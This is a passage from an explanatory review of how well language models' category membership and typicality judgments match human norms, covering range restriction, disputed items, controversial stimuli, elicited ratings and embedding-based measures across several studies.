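The correlation also falls when a researcher looks only at doubtful items. About 38 percent of the items have a human score between −0.5 and 0.5, and among these the correlation is only about 0.51, although neither judge has changed. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The human scores vary much less among these items (their standard deviation is 0.28 instead of 1), while the part of the model's score that is unrelated to the person's varies as much as before (a standard deviation of 0.44). The two judges give the same answer to 69 percent of these items and to 96 percent of the others. So a correlation of 0.9 for a whole list may be consistent with a correlation of 0.5 for its disputed items.

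Range restriction also affects Alexander's tails. Among items with a human score above 2, the correlation falls to about 0.57, so the two judges will often disagree about which item is the best example, but almost never about whether these items belong. At the edge of the category, they disagree about membership itself. A system that tries to make people as happy as possible will tend to select items in the tail, while one that must respect a limit is more likely to encounter items at the edge.

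If the model's cut-off rises from 0 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the model still ranks items exactly as before but is stricter about which ones it accepts. The table gives the probability that it agrees with the person on items the person accepts.

| Person's score | Model's cut-off at 0 | Model's cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 26% |
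| 0.1 | 58% | 17% |

The correlation is still 0.9 because it depends only on the scores, not the cut-off, and the same is true of a rank correlation. A researcher who compared only typicality rankings would find no difference between the two versions of the model, and one who tested only the clearest members would find almost none. Yet the stricter model rejects about three quarters of the items that the person scores at 0.25 and accepts.

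The shift is easy to see in membership judgments, where the person answers "yes" to half of the items and the stricter model to only 31 percent. Overall agreement falls only from 86 to about 79 percent, but the disagreements now go almost entirely one way. When the person and the model use the same cut-off, 7 percent of items get a "yes" from the person alone and 7 percent from the model alone. With the stricter cut-off for the model, these figures are 20 percent and 1 percent. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

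### Comparing like with like

Two people would also show low agreement near the boundary. If their scores correlated at 0.9, the numbers would be the same as for a person and a model, including the 58 percent. People's scores actually correlate less than that, at 0.6 or lower in Barsalou's typicality ratings. With a correlation of 0.6, two people would agree on 70 percent of all items and on 53 percent of items at *x* = 0.1.

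A drop in agreement from clear items to disputed ones is therefore not evidence that a model has a different concept. The model's agreement with people on disputed items should be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same items. In the example, two people whose scores correlate at 0.9 and who share a cut-off would agree on 69 percent of the items between −0.5 and 0.5, while the stricter model would agree with the first person on only 61 percent of them. That 8-point gap is evidence of a difference between the model and people, but the much larger drop from 96 to 69 percent also occurs between people.

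Researchers must score the model and the human baseline against the same target, either one person's judgments or the average of many people's. It is also better to have a separate group select the disputed items, because some items split a group by chance and will divide a second group less. Using the same group to select the items and to set the baseline makes the baseline too low, so the model looks better than it is.

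Unlike in the example, real lists don't follow a bell curve, and people's cut-offs and the features they rely on vary. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as predictions, but the difference between ranking items and drawing a boundary does not depend on them.

### Choosing items on which models disagree

Disputed items are also useful because clear ones hardly distinguish one model from another. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) addresses this problem in vision research. Many neural networks recognise ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which network recognises them as people do. The researchers therefore made images on which two networks disagree. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and another as a 3, people's answers must count against at least one of them.

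Each of these images began as random noise, which was changed step by step to raise a score. For the digits 7 and 3, the score was the lowest of four probabilities: that the first network detects a 7, that it doesn't detect a 3, that the second network detects a 3, and that it doesn't detect a 7. The score was therefore high only when all four were high. Thirty people then viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones and rated how likely it was that each digit was present.

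Over the whole set, people's answers were best predicted by a generative network, which learns what each digit looks like and finds the digit that best accounts for the image. But networks that learn only to attach labels predicted people's answers better on the ordinary images, so a test using only those images would have misidentified the best predictor. Every network scored below the human baseline, which the researchers calculated by comparing each person's answers with the average of everyone else's.

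The same approach works for language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with those of nine models, ranging from simple tables of word pairs to GPT-2 (2019). On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly, and even the table of word pairs did quite well. On pairs where two models disagreed, the models differed clearly, and six of the nine fell significantly below the human baseline. GPT-2 did best overall but still made some strange predictions. It rated a sentence about the whereabouts of someone called Vernon Roche as more likely than one about what causes rust, but all ten people who saw the pair chose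 the one about rust. The ranking is out of date because these models are now very old, but the method doesn't depend on which models are compared.

A researcher could take two language models that match human typicality norms equally well, ask both whether the item belongs to the category in thousands of item-category pairs, and have people judge only the pairs on which the models disagree. This would efficiently show which model's category boundaries are closer to people's, but a model's rate of agreement with people on these pairs would not show how often it agrees with them on everyday vocabulary.

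Testing models on items where they disagree can't reveal mistakes that both make. This is a bigger problem for language models trained on much the same text than for networks with very different designs. Disputed categories also weaken the guarantee that at least one model is wrong. If people split evenly over whether bookends are furniture, a model that always says "yes" and one that always says "no" each agree with half of them, so the item can't show which model is closer to human judgment. A researcher can still find that both models differ from people by comparing each model's proportion of "yes" answers with the human proportion.

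## Typicality ratings obtained from language models

Many comparisons of language models with people rely on typicality ratings, for which human norms are plentiful. Researchers can get a typicality gradient from a model in two main ways. They can give it the words "A robin is a", measure the probability it assigns to "bird" as the next word, and repeat this for penguins, ostriches and other birds. Or they can ask the model for a rating, much as Rosch asked her students.

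Next-word probabilities and requested ratings measure different things. The probability of the next word depends on what people tend to write, and people seldom write "A sparrow is a bird", because everyone knows it. After "A penguin is a", the word "bird" also shares the probability with words like "flightless". Asking the model for a rating avoids these problems, but it only works if the model can follow instructions and use a numerical scale, which older models often could not do.

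### Sentence probabilities

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text*, used sentence probabilities to test language models on the 565 items in Rosch's 1975 norms. The models included GPT-2, which reads from left to right and predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. All the models are very small by current standards.

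The researchers measured the probability of the category given the item, rather than the item given the category. This way, the model predicts the same word, "bird", for every item on the bird list, so "chicken" gets no advantage from being a common word. Models also break rare words into pieces. RoBERTa, for example, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". Since "ich" is almost certain after "ostr", predicting the item would make "ostrich" look far too probable.

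Correlations between the models' probabilities and Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Misra and colleagues also tested a program that only counts how often sequences of up to five words occur in English Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but several of the smaller neural models did little better, so much of the match may come from common word sequences. Larger models tended to follow the human ratings more closely, except in the ALBERT family.

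The models also had a flatter typicality gradient than people. The researchers split each category into a more typical and a less typical half and rescaled all scores from 0 to 1. Every model gave the typical half higher scores, but the gap between the halves was smaller than in the human ratings. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because log probabilities and ratings from 1 to 7 are different kinds of number, and a few extreme values can squeeze all the others together after rescaling.

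Their other experiment tested whether typicality affects what a model infers. Osherson and colleagues found in 1990 that people are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. Misra and colleagues invented properties, so that the answer could not already be in the models' training data, and measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax" for 12,180 such pairs.

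A model might give the conclusion a high probability just because it tends to repeat "can dax", or because the words in the first sentence raise that probability regardless of their order. The researchers estimated these effects by attaching the same property to a different category and by shuffling the words of the first sentence. Together, the two effects accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the scores. After the researchers statistically controlled for them, the scores still correlated with Rosch's ratings at 0.27 to 0.45. Model size made almost no difference to these correlations, and left-to-right models did somewhat better than blank-filling models of similar size.

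Misra and colleagues tested only small models and questioned them in only one way, so their experiments don't support their general conclusion that text alone is not enough to learn typicality as people know it. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (Renner, Denis and colleagues, 2023) applied several methods to BERT alone and found that the choice of method matters a lot. One method turned the sentence around and measured the probability of "robin" in "A ___ is a bird". This worked better than the 2021 method on Morrow and Duffy's 2005 norms (about 0.39 against 0.34 and 0.28 for the two age groups) but worse on Rosch's norms (0.30 against 0.40).

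BERT's highest correlations, 0.39 to 0.47, came from its internal vectors, using a procedure that separated the different senses of words like "orange". A measure based on WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words, did about equally well once Renner and colleagues combined it with word frequencies. Combining the BERT and WordNet measures gave 0.53 to 0.55. A low correlation from one method is therefore poor evidence that a model has no typicality gradient, because another method may find one in the same model.

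Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, worried that results from a single model, like those from a single person, could be flukes. They made 50 variants of each of nine models, each with a random tenth of the model's neurons switched off, and tested all 50 on every item. They don't claim that the variants differ from one another as people do. When they repeated the 2021 experiment, the correlation over all items was lower for the variants than for the original models, so single models had overstated the effect.

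The researchers also analyzed each category separately, which is better than pooling all 565 items, since "bird" and "furniture" may differ in probability for reasons unrelated to typicality. In nearly every category, the gradient ran in the same direction as people's, although some models had no reliable gradient for tools or vegetables. BERT matched people most closely on categories whose members are common in its training text. The correlation between a category's average word frequency and its match with people was 0.98 when the researchers left out tools and toys, which did not fit the pattern. With all ten categories it was 0.70, which is the safer figure.

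In the blank-filling models, ratings differed more between variants for atypical items than for typical ones, as they do between people, while the left-to-right models showed the reverse. The researchers suspect this reversal occurs because people are reluctant to write obvious sentences, but they could not test this without GPT-2's training data.

### Asking for a rating

In February 2023, Heyman and Heyman asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to rate the typicality of whole lists of items (*The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, 2023). They used the 2005 English norms, which cover 11 categories, and 2008 Dutch norms, which cover 15 categories, each rated by 28 students. ChatGPT received the Dutch items in English translation. They collected the ratings twice, a few days apart, in separate chats. The table shows some of the correlations.

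| Category | With Dutch norms | With English norms (younger raters) | Between two sessions, Dutch list | Between two sessions, English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| vegetables | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| tools | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| fruit | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| musical instruments | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| average of all categories | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

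ChatGPT was about as consistent as a person. Barsalou found that a person's own ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.8 after one to four weeks. For the Dutch norms, the researchers also compared ChatGPT with individual students by correlating each set of ratings with the average. ChatGPT's correlation was lower than that of any of the 28 students for birds, but higher than all of theirs for musical instruments. Over all categories, it was slightly below the typical student's.

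Inconsistency between sessions can only explain a small part of the poor matches. If a set of ratings correlates with its own repetition at *q*, random variation in it multiplies its correlation with anything else by √*q*. For the Dutch bird list, √0.69 is 0.83, so correcting for ChatGPT's inconsistency raises the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.23. For vegetables, the correction barely changes the correlation, because ChatGPT ranked them in much the same way both times, though not as the Dutch speakers did. This mismatch may partly come from the translations and from the difference between what Dutch speakers eat and what English texts describe.

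Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, asked GPT-4 to rate how typical a text was of a category, from 0 to 100. The texts were 1,000 book descriptions for the mystery genre, a similar set for romance, and 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, which GPT-4 rated once for each party. About 10 people had rated each book for its genre, and about 15 had rated each tweet for each party. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 for mystery, 0.91 for romance, 0.85 for the Democratic Party and 0.78 for the Republican Party. A version of BERT that the researchers had trained on 680,000 labelled book descriptions did slightly worse on books, and one trained on a million tweets did clearly worse on tweets.

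Older models failed at the same task. A GPT-3 model's ratings of books had a slightly negative correlation with people's, and over 90 percent of its ratings of tweets were exactly 50. The model may have been unable to use the scale, and these results do not show that it lacked information about which texts were typical. Another GPT-3 model, curie, gave no usable answers at first, but the researchers got excellent results from it after further training.

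The most direct comparison across languages is *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with human norms for eight categories in five languages. The prompt explained typicality and told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country. The model rated each item ten times from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The training shares in the table are estimates for the larger model GPT-4o, since OpenAI does not publish them.

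| Language | People behind the norms | Estimated share of training text | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 university students | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English | 246 American adults of all ages | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 participants | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 psychology students | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | over 300 children aged 3 to 12 | 2.3% | 0.17 |

The amount of training text explains little of the difference between languages, since results were better in French than in English with about a tenth as much text. The human data differ too much to rank the languages fairly. A model answering as a 35-year-old unsurprisingly disagrees with Portuguese children, and an ordering based on 20 Germans will be quite noisy.

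Ratings from German and Spanish prompts correlated more strongly with the American norms (above 0.58) than with the German and Spanish norms. This does not show that the model applies American standards in every language, because the two kinds of correlation are not comparable. The comparison between languages used only the items that all five sets of norms had in common, usually about ten per category, while the comparison within a language used the full lists.

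These norms also measure typicality indirectly. Participants named as many members of a category as they could, and an item's typicality is the proportion of people who named it. An item that one person in ten names may be a clear member that few people think of or a disputed one that most would reject, and the proportion doesn't show which.

Models can also be asked to list category members. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, had 365 Italian speakers name kinds of everyday things, such as dogs, hammers and firs, for 187 categories, and gave eight models the same task. Mistral's NeMo model matched people best, but only 24 percent of the five kinds it produced most readily were also among people's top five. Some of the kinds the models listed don't exist, such as a "red California fir". For other categories, the models listed more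 real kinds than the participants did. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the participants named 5.

No model in these comparisons is newer than GPT-4o-mini and the Llama models, which date from 2024. These results are a poor guide to 2026 models, whose ratings may well be closer to people's.

### Agreement between different sets of human norms

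The 2005 norms provide a human–human baseline for these correlations. They contain separate ratings from 54 younger and 54 older adults, which correlate at 0.86 on average. Renner and colleagues also compared both sets with Rosch's ratings on the items that both studies used, and the correlations were only 0.66 and 0.57.

The 1980 norms had an average correlation of 0.87 with Rosch's, but their raters were also American students and only a few years separated the two studies. The 2005 raters were British, answered a differently worded question and gave their ratings thirty years after Rosch's, so the order of cars, clothes and toys had probably changed. Typicality also differs between countries much more for some categories than for others. In the five sets of norms that Gupta and colleagues used, the median correlation between two languages was about 0.78 for sports and 0.77 for vehicles,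 but only 0.15 for vegetables. These figures are rough because each category had only about ten shared items, but the difference between vehicles and vegetables is very large.

Heyman and Heyman used the 2005 norms too, so the different methods can be set side by side. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Compared with the 2005 norms | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| how often the item's name occurs in Wikipedia | 0.32 | 0.30 |
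| BERT's probability for the category after the item | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT's requested ratings | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Rosch's American students, 1975 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| the other age group in the same study | 0.86 | 0.86 |

ChatGPT agreed with the British raters about as well as the American students of 1975 did, but much less well than the younger and older British raters agreed with each other. The first comparison is a reasonable way to test whether the model has a human typicality gradient at all, but the second is the right one for deciding whether a model can replace British raters.

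The comparison puts ChatGPT at a slight disadvantage because it uses a single round of ChatGPT's ratings but averages the ratings of dozens of people. Averaging many rounds would remove the random variation in ChatGPT's ratings. With a correlation of 0.84 between sessions, this could raise the match with the younger raters from 0.64 (the ordinary correlation) to 0.64/√0.84, or about 0.70, which is still far below 0.86.

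### Memorised norms and word frequency

Rosch's norms are among the best-known data in psychology, so a model's training text may include published ratings. Heyman and Heyman raise this possibility for ChatGPT, which once added that typicality is subjective and referred to the 1975 paper by Rosch and Mervis. Gupta and colleagues can't rule it out for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI doesn't disclose the training data.

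ChatGPT probably did not simply copy a table of published ratings. If it had, its ratings would have matched people's almost perfectly for some categories, and it would hardly have done worse than every student on Dutch birds. A subtler form of contamination is harder to rule out. Many textbooks and web pages explain typicality with robins and penguins, and Gupta and colleagues even used this example in their prompt. A model that had learned the standard examples of typical and atypical birds could rate those correctly without knowing how people rate the birds in between. This would raise the correlation for the whole list without showing whether the model rates the intermediate birds as people do.

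The tweets give the best protection against memorisation, because members of Congress posted them in 2023 and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 must have worked out their typicality from the text. But people write a lot about the two American parties, so this result doesn't show that a model would do as well with new ratings of vegetables. The Italian data were also unpublished when the models were trained, and the match was much weaker there. However, the models, language, categories and method also differed, so the contrast is not evidence that published norms explain ChatGPT's better results.

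Word frequency is the other obvious alternative explanation. People may find common things more typical because they meet them more often, and a model might produce a similar ordering just by favouring common words. On the 2005 norms, frequency alone correlates with the human ratings at 0.32 and 0.30. On Rosch's norms, the correlation is only 0.06, and Roberts and colleagues found no relation between Rosch's rankings and how often the items occur in BERT's training text. Renner and colleagues think the wording of the question explains the difference between the two sets of norms.

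A short calculation shows how much frequency could explain. Let *r* be the correlation between a model and people, and *f* the correlation between word frequency and people. The partial correlation is what remains between the model and people after taking out whatever each shares with frequency. If *r* is larger than *f*, then however closely the model follows frequency, the partial correlation is at least

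√((*r*² − *f*²) / (1 − *f*²)).

For ChatGPT and the younger British raters, *r* is 0.63 and *f* is 0.32, so a correlation of at least 0.57 remains after controlling for frequency. For BERT's sentence probabilities and the same raters, *r* is 0.34 and as little as 0.1 might remain, but only if the probabilities follow frequency almost exactly. Frequency can't explain BERT's match with Rosch's norms, where *r* is 0.40 and *f* is 0.06, which leaves 0.39. These results are approximate because they use averages over categories. Frequency may account for much of the match with human ratings in some of the older work, but it does not account for ChatGPT's.

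### Items in the middle of the scale

None of these studies reports, in its main results, a separate figure for items in the middle of the human scale, where most disputed members are. Misra and colleagues only compared the more typical half of each category with the less typical half, which split the middle items between the two groups. Heyman and Heyman reported one correlation for each category, which they acknowledge cannot capture differences between individual people.

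A correlation over a whole list can hide poor agreement on the doubtful items through range restriction, and it can be high even when a model has no gradient within categories. Suppose that people give mystery books an average typicality of 75 and other books an average of 15, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group and equal numbers of books in the two groups. A program that rated every mystery book 80 and every other book 20 would have no gradient within either group, but its ratings would still correlate with people's at 0.89, because the difference between the groups accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the human ratings and the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

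GPT-4 did better than a program that knew only whether each text belonged to the category would have done. Le Mens and colleagues calculated the correlation between GPT-4's typicality ratings and people's separately for texts inside and outside each category, where such a program would score zero.

| Category | All texts | Texts in the category | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mystery | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
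| romance | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Democratic Party | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Republican Party | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

For all four categories, agreement was lowest among the category's own texts, and for the two parties it fell by a third or more. Range restriction must explain some of the drop, and the human averages are uncertain because each text had only 10 to 15 raters. The researchers compared GPT-4 with other automatic measures but not with a second group of raters, so it isn't clear how far these figures fall below people's agreement with each other. The split between members and non-members also groups a tweet that could have come from either party with a partisan attack.

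The researchers also turned GPT-4's ratings into yes-or-no answers by counting anything above 50 as a member. These answers matched the most common genre label for about 90 percent of books and the author's actual party for close to 80 percent of tweets. These comparisons do not show whether GPT-4 puts the category boundary where readers would.

The Italian study comes closest to testing doubtful items. For each of the 187 categories, Pedrotti and colleagues took the kinds that people thought of most and least readily. For drinking glasses, these were a glass tumbler and a shot glass. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence saying that a tumbler is a type of glass than to the same sentence about a shot glass. When the two kinds were far apart in the human data, the largest Llama model was correct 70 percent of the time. When they were close, this fell to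 59 percent, and most of the other models scored below chance.

The close group had 57 pairs, so 59 percent is about 34 correct answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten. Some pairs may not have a stable order even among people, because only about 30 Italians listed kinds for each category, and another 30 might have ordered the closer pairs differently. The probability of the whole sentence also depends on how common the item's name is, an influence that Misra and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

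The close pairs also differ from disputed cases. Every item on the list was named by at least a tenth of the participants when they were asked for members of its category, and hardly anyone would deny that a shot glass is a glass. The results suggest that the models had difficulty ordering members of similar typicality, but they don't show how a model would treat disputed cases such as a bookend or a tomato.

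## Typicality in the internal vectors of forty models

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for typicality in its embeddings, or internal vectors. If the vector for "robin" lies closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" does, the model has something like a typicality gradient, whether or not it can use a rating scale. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models this way, the largest such comparison, and presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

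They digitised 1,049 items from three experiments: 48 items in eight categories from Rosch's 1973 work, 552 in ten categories from her 1975 norms, and 449 in 18 categories from the 1978 Princeton study. Most of the models are decoders, which process text from left to right, like GPT-2 and the models behind most chatbots. The largest decoder has 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A few models are encoders like BERT. The comparison also includes Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. It leaves out closed models because companies don't release their vectors, and the newest models in it date from early 2025.

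### Clusters and categories

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the vectors. To test whether the vectors group items as people do, Shani and colleagues put each item into a sentence such as "This is a robin" and took the vector for the item's name from every layer. They then used a clustering program to sort each list's items into as many clusters as the list has categories, and compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI).

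Mutual information measures how much one way of sorting items reveals about another. Suppose the items are a robin, a sparrow, a penguin, a hammer, a saw and a drill, and the program puts the robin and the sparrow in one cluster and everything else in another. Someone who knows nothing about an item needs one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) to learn whether it is a bird or a tool. Someone who knows its cluster needs only 0.54 bits on average, since everything in the first cluster is a bird and most things in the second are tools. The mutual information (MI) is the difference, 0.46 bits. Random clusters of the same sizes would give 0.18 bits on average, and the adjusted measure subtracts this:

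AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (H − expected MI),

where H is the average information content of the two sortings, here 0.96 bits. The AMI is therefore 0.28/0.78, or about 0.36. It is 1 when the two sortings are identical and about 0 when they match only by chance.

AMI was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size, and Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models. The modern models' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer on the same items they used to score it. Even so, 0.55 is far above chance, and the vectors clearly contain the broad categories. These categories also appear early in training. In OLMo-7B, which has published intermediate versions, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training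 steps.

### Disputed items in the clustering test

Shani and colleagues conclude that models broadly agree with human category boundaries, but AMI treats every item as having exactly one correct category. If a model's vectors group the tomato with vegetables and the list has it under fruit, that counts as an error, even if people are evenly divided. A model that misplaced thirty doubtful items could therefore score much the same as one that misplaced thirty obvious ones.

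The 1978 list is a particularly poor source of correct answers. Hampton counted at least 324 disputed pairs among the 492 published, which leaves at most 168 undisputed. Even if all 168 are among the 449 digitised items, the students disagreed on at least 281 of the 449 (63 percent). The undisputed pairs also include clear non-members, such as a cucumber as furniture. Unless such pairs were among the 43 left out of the digitised list, the "correct" cluster for a cucumber is the one with the chairs. People who sorted these items into 18 piles would not reproduce the labels either, so an AMI of 1 is the wrong standard for this list.

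Shani (2025) published the digitised data in *human-concepts* with columns only for the item, its category, its typicality score and the experiment it came from. The dataset leaves out the students' membership judgments, which the 1978 appendix lists, so the clustering result can't show whether models draw boundaries where people do. Somebody could add those judgments from the appendix and check whether the items that fall between a model's clusters are the ones the students disagreed about.

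### Closeness to the category name

The researchers measured typicality as the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector of its category's name. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and "bird" was (1, 1), "robin" (4, 6) and "penguin" (1, 0). The cosine between "robin" and "bird" is (4 × 1 + 6 × 1)/(√52 × √2), or 0.98, and the cosine between "penguin" and "bird" is 0.71, so the robin is the more typical bird. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between these cosines and human typicality.

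They did this at each model's input layer, where every word or piece of a word has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the sentence, and at the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories. The table gives some of the correlations for the two longer lists.

| Model | 1975 list, input layer | 1975 list, best clustering layer | 1978 list, input layer | 1978 list, best clustering layer |
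|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (one layer only) | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| CLIP text encoder, 63 million parameters | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large, 340 million | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Shani and colleagues report their highest correlation for BERT, 0.38, on the 1973 list. That list has only 48 items, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Most of the decoders are below 0.15 on the longer lists. Two sets of American norms agreed at 0.87, and even the older models that Misra and colleagues tested scored as high as 0.41 when measured by sentence probability. Shani and colleagues infer that language models hold flat statistical associations between items and category names and lack the prototype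 structure of human concepts.

They also describe a trade-off in which the layers that best separate categories are the worst at preserving typicality. This holds for BERT and CLIP, but the paper's detailed results don't support it as a general rule. Of the 30 models with correlations for both layers, 21 had a lower correlation at the best clustering layer on the 48-item list, but only 15 did on the 1975 list (13 were higher and two were equal) and 18 on the 1978 list. Most of these differences are small and involve correlations that are close to zero.

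Pooling the categories may also have lowered the correlations. The researchers' significance marks show that they computed one correlation for each list, not one for each category. With 552 items, a correlation must exceed about 0.083 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and they mark 0.084 as significant but not 0.082. Pooling can lower a correlation when cosines are on different scales in different categories. Suppose that all vehicles had higher cosines with "vehicle" than any piece of furniture had with "furniture", and so on through the ten categories, with no overlap. If the human ratings were spread evenly in every category, a model that ordered each category exactly as people do would get a pooled correlation of only 1/10. Real categories overlap, so the loss must be smaller, but a pooled correlation of 0.1 is weak evidence that a model has no gradient within categories.

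*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) offers a partial check by using the same data but correlating the rankings within each category. The vectors still largely failed to match human typicality, so pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Because the paper kept the earlier study's sentence template and cosine measure, it confirms that the measure gives low correlations with human typicality but can't settle whether it is a good measure of typicality.

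### Vectors and answers

There are good reasons to doubt the measure. At the input layer, a model has looked up stored vectors for a word's pieces but has not yet combined them. Items in these lists have about two pieces on average in most of the models, and averaging the vectors for "ostr" and "ich" may reveal little about ostriches. In large decoders, the input vectors also barely contain the categories. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the AMI at the input layer was 0.03 or less on all three lists. Vectors that can't separate birds from furniture are unlikely to rank birds by typicality. The low correlation shows only that the information is missing at the input layer, and the model may still have it in later layers.

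In later layers, the vectors are better but the cosine can be misleading, because all the vectors in a layer tend to share a large component that can hide the differences between words. In the example with two numbers, adding 10 to the first number of every vector turns "bird" into (11, 1), "robin" into (14, 6) and "penguin" into (11, 0). The cosine with "bird" is now 0.95 for "robin" and more than 0.99 for "penguin", so the order has reversed even though the words have the same positions relative to one another.

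Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, avoided both problems by leaving out the input layer and subtracting the average vector before computing cosines. They tested how closely the similarities inside a model match the similarities in its answers. They gave eight instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) a list of 5,000 nouns. For each noun, a model went through the rest of the list 16 words at a time and chose the two most closely related words from each set. If a model tended to choose the same words for two nouns, the researchers counted those nouns as similar.

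Across 500,000 word pairs, these similarities correlated at 0.43 with the ones inside the model, averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors. The correlation was only 0.18 when the models produced associated words freely. A model's internal similarities correlated much more closely with the average of the other seven models' internal similarities, at 0.74, than with its own answers. The correlation with the choices was 0.35 for vectors averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, with the best match about 72 percent of the way through the layers. It was 0.46 for vectors taken from the task's own instructions, with the best match about 30 percent of the way through.

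The experiment measured relatedness, not typicality, and some of the mismatch must come from noise in the choices. But it helps explain how a model's vectors could have a typicality correlation near 0.1 even if the ratings it gives when asked reach 0.69, as GPT-4o-mini's did in English. These two results come from different models, and none of these studies measured both in one model on the same items. Until one does, the vector results shouldn't count as evidence that the models have no human-like gradient.

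Bolik and colleagues tried a more interpretable measure than the cosine. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of the features correspond to recognisable topics or properties. They scored each pair of words by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for either. If one word activated four features and another three, and two were the same, the score would be 2/5. This seems closer to Rosch and Mervis's explanation of typicality by shared attributes. However, the scores were essentially uncorrelated with human typicality in most categories, and their best clusters matched human categories less well than the best clusters from the ordinary vectors.

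A further experiment suggests why. When the researchers added an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", between 20 and 60 percent of the features active on the noun usually disappeared, even though a yellow shovel is no less a shovel. More disappeared as they added further adjectives. Many of the missing features had been active in earlier layers, so the model may still have been using the information. But if one such adjective changes the features this much, a typicality score based on a single sentence template is fragile.

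### The compression account

Shani and colleagues explain their findings by a trade-off between simplicity and detail. A system that put every item in one category would have very little to remember but would lose all the differences between items, while one that gave every item its own category would lose nothing but have a great deal to remember. They combine the two costs in one formula, adapted from information theory:

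L = I(X; C) + β × D.

The first term is the memory needed to record which category each item is in, measured as the mutual information between the items X and the categories C. For N items and categories of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it equals log₂N − (1/N) Σ *n* log₂*n*. The second term, D, is the distortion, which is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their own category. The weight β determines how much distortion matters relative to memory, and the researchers set it to 1. A lower L is better.

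If four birds and four tools have an average squared distance of 2 from their common centre, putting them all in one category requires no memory and gives an L of 2. Eight categories of one item each have no distortion but require 3 bits, so L is 3. Separate categories for birds and tools require 1 bit, and if the average squared distance within them is 0.3, L is 1.3, the lowest and therefore the best of the three values.

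The clusters from the models' vectors had lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters the researchers tried. They conclude that language models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve nuance and help with flexible reasoning. They suggest that human-like AI may need some of this inefficiency.

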